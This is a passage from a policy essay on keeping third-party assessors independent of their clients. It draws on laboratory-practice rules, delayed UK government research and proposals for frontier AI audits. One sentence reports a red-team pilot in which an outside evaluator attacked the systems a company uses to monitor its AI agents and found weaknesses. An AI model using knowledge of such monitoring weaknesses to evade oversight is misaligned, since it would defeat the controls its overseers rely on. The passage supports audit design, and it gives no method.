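The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found similar problems at other laboratories, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules took effect in June 1979, and EPA set matching standards in 1983. The rules cover how a laboratory operates, cares for its animals, documents each test and handles its data. With good records, an inspector can trace a number in a report back to a particular animal on a particular day. Someone faking a study then has to invent consistent records covering months or years, which is much harder than inventing a single table. It is hard to say how much fraud the rules have prevented, because nobody has a reliable count of invented studies from before or after they took effect.

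Good records do little to prevent biased study design, because a laboratory can perfectly document a test that uses too few animals or too low a dose to reveal any harm. The client can also influence the wording of the report. In 1975 IBT sent its largest customer, Monsanto, a draft that called one of the company's industrial chemicals "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT did. Monsanto could have made the same request even if the study's data had been genuine.

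Scientists later argued about these limits in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010), two critics of the chemical wrote that every industry-funded study had found no effect at low doses, while more than 200 government-funded animal studies had found one. They argued that following the laboratory rules doesn't make a study valid. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), writing for industry associations in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, called the rules indispensable, partly because they believed outsiders should be able to review the raw records. Both arguments can be right, since a study can have honest records and still be unable to detect harm.

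Similar rules for AI would require assessors to keep every prompt, reply and software setting, so that a second team could check them. Assessors would have to store these records themselves, because several AI companies deliberately keep no copy.

### British research that came out late

A client that can't block a report may still be able to delay it until few people care. In 2016 Sir Stephen Sedley, a former appeal court judge, investigated delays to research that the British government had commissioned. He did so for Sense about Science, a campaign group of which he was a trustee. According to Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (2016), he found "no recent evidence" that departments had suppressed unwelcome studies indefinitely, but many examples of delay for political reasons. UKAuthority reported that departments were more likely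 to publish promptly when the findings suited ministers. Sedley's examples of delay included studies of food banks and of other countries' drug laws.

Much of the problem was poor organisation. The government spent about £2.5 billion a year on policy research but didn't know how many studies it had commissioned. Only four of 24 departments kept a database of them, according to LocalGov, and officials often resorted to Google to find research. Rutter concluded in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy* that Sedley had mostly found disorganisation. But that disorganisation made it impossible to tell how often officials had manipulated publication, and it weakens Vaganay's finding that ministries published virtually all their evaluations.

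In March 2017 Baroness O'Neill, an independent member of the House of Lords, asked whether the government would respond to Sedley and publish a register of the research it commissioned. When the matter came up again that June, the minister, Lord Young, said that departments could already publish research on the government's website (Parallel Parliament, 2017). Unlike the website, a register would also list commissioned research that departments hadn't published. Sedley's inquiry is good evidence that clients use their control over timing, but it can't show how much a duty to publish would help.

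Delay would probably do more harm in AI than in British policy, because the leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure Kalkar and colleagues cite.

### What the AI proposals would change

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels that would let readers know how much an audit could have detected. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more non-public material and examine the whole company instead of a single system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, but say that the top two aren't yet feasible.

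A label like this helps readers discount a weak audit, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing one. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, the regulator knew exactly how lenient the test was and still approved 30 unsafe systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore add rules about conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. Auditors could also choose their own measures and widen the scope when they found something unexpected. The proposal doesn't set a new way to pay auditors and only calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

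*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes largely doing away with the fixed scope. Outside evaluators would work inside the company continuously, with the same access as an employee who does similar work. The company would need a specific reason to refuse a request for information. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive material. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body.

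An evaluator working with no end date can follow an unexpected lead without renegotiating a contract, which is also the main advantage of cost-plus contracts in construction. Some early evidence suggests that inside access helps. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The pilot was short and covered only some of the monitoring systems, so it is better evidence for access than for a permanent presence.

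The proposal from Kalkar and colleagues goes furthest in separating the assessor from the client. It would legally require AI companies to pay into a common fund, and the fund's independent administrator would choose, assign and pay the assessors. A company could object to an assessor who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't pick the replacement. This would remove most of the assessor's reason to please the company, because the company would no longer decide who gets the next job.

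Each assessor would also record a plan before testing, much as drug researchers register a trial. The report would separate the planned tests from anything the assessor explored later, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding. Suppose a company withholds the records of three of its ten internal systems, and the assessor finds no problems in the other seven. If the report can only say pass or fail, the assessor will struggle to justify a fail, so the company gains by hiding its worst systems. If the assessor can report insufficient evidence, the company gains only if the regulator treats that finding as a pass. Kalkar and colleagues leave that decision to the regulator.

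The proposal keeps some drawbacks of a fixed scope. The administrator would pay at agreed milestones and check that the assessor had followed its plan, and an oversight body would review any change to the scope or budget. An assessor that found something strange would have to persuade officials, instead of the company, to approve a change. This would better protect the assessor's independence, but it could be just as slow.

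A common fund has only partial precedents. American drug makers have paid fees toward the government's review of their drugs since 1992, and listed companies pay for the board that inspects their auditors. But drug makers still commission their own trials, and companies still choose their own auditors. The Gujarat reform is a closer match, and it included backchecks. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their proposed fund to repeat assessments, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto the repeats.

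A voluntary fund would be weaker because it would depend on its funders to keep contributing. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust is legally separate from Meta, but the board still depends on the company to top up the trust.

Money can also give an assessor more freedom than free computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or access it required never had more than partial independence. This is partly because the paper defines independence to include the ability to run and repeat a test. Still, if an assessor rents its own computers, a company that dislikes its report can't take them away.

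American states have adopted only parts of these ideas. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have an annual audit by financially independent auditors, but the law has the developer "retain" the auditor, so the client still does the hiring. California will give official status to qualified assessors, but doesn't require any company to use one. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

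### What the reforms would cost

Strict conflict rules would exclude people from a field that already has too few. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted a team the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, the teams would need 36 full-time staff. A waiting period for people who recently left an AI company would rule out some of those who know most about how the companies work. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training, but new assessors may take years to become good at the job.

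The proposals also differ on continuity. Kalkar and colleagues want to spread assignments among qualified assessors, while Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay inside a company so that they can track changes. Rotating assessors means losing their knowledge of the company, but a permanent team may come to report fewer problems, as returning factory auditors did. One compromise would be to keep the team in place and have a different organisation regularly check its conclusions.

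Each extra person with inside access adds to the risk that a company's secrets will leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work and limiting what they can take off the premises. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body, or a contractor it trusts, do the vetting. That would make it harder for a company to exclude critics, but would also give the company less control over who sees its secrets.

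Public money would remove the company's influence over pay but could increase ministers' influence. The British government delayed reports that embarrassed it, and Dutch justice officials put pressure on their own ministry's researchers. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed might also prefer reassuring findings, while one hostile to them might prefer alarming ones. Kalkar and colleagues note that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones. They suggest that the body that approves and oversees the assessors could sit outside government, partly to protect it from political changes and limits on public salaries. Politicians would probably still have some influence, because the plan needs a law to collect the money and a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget.
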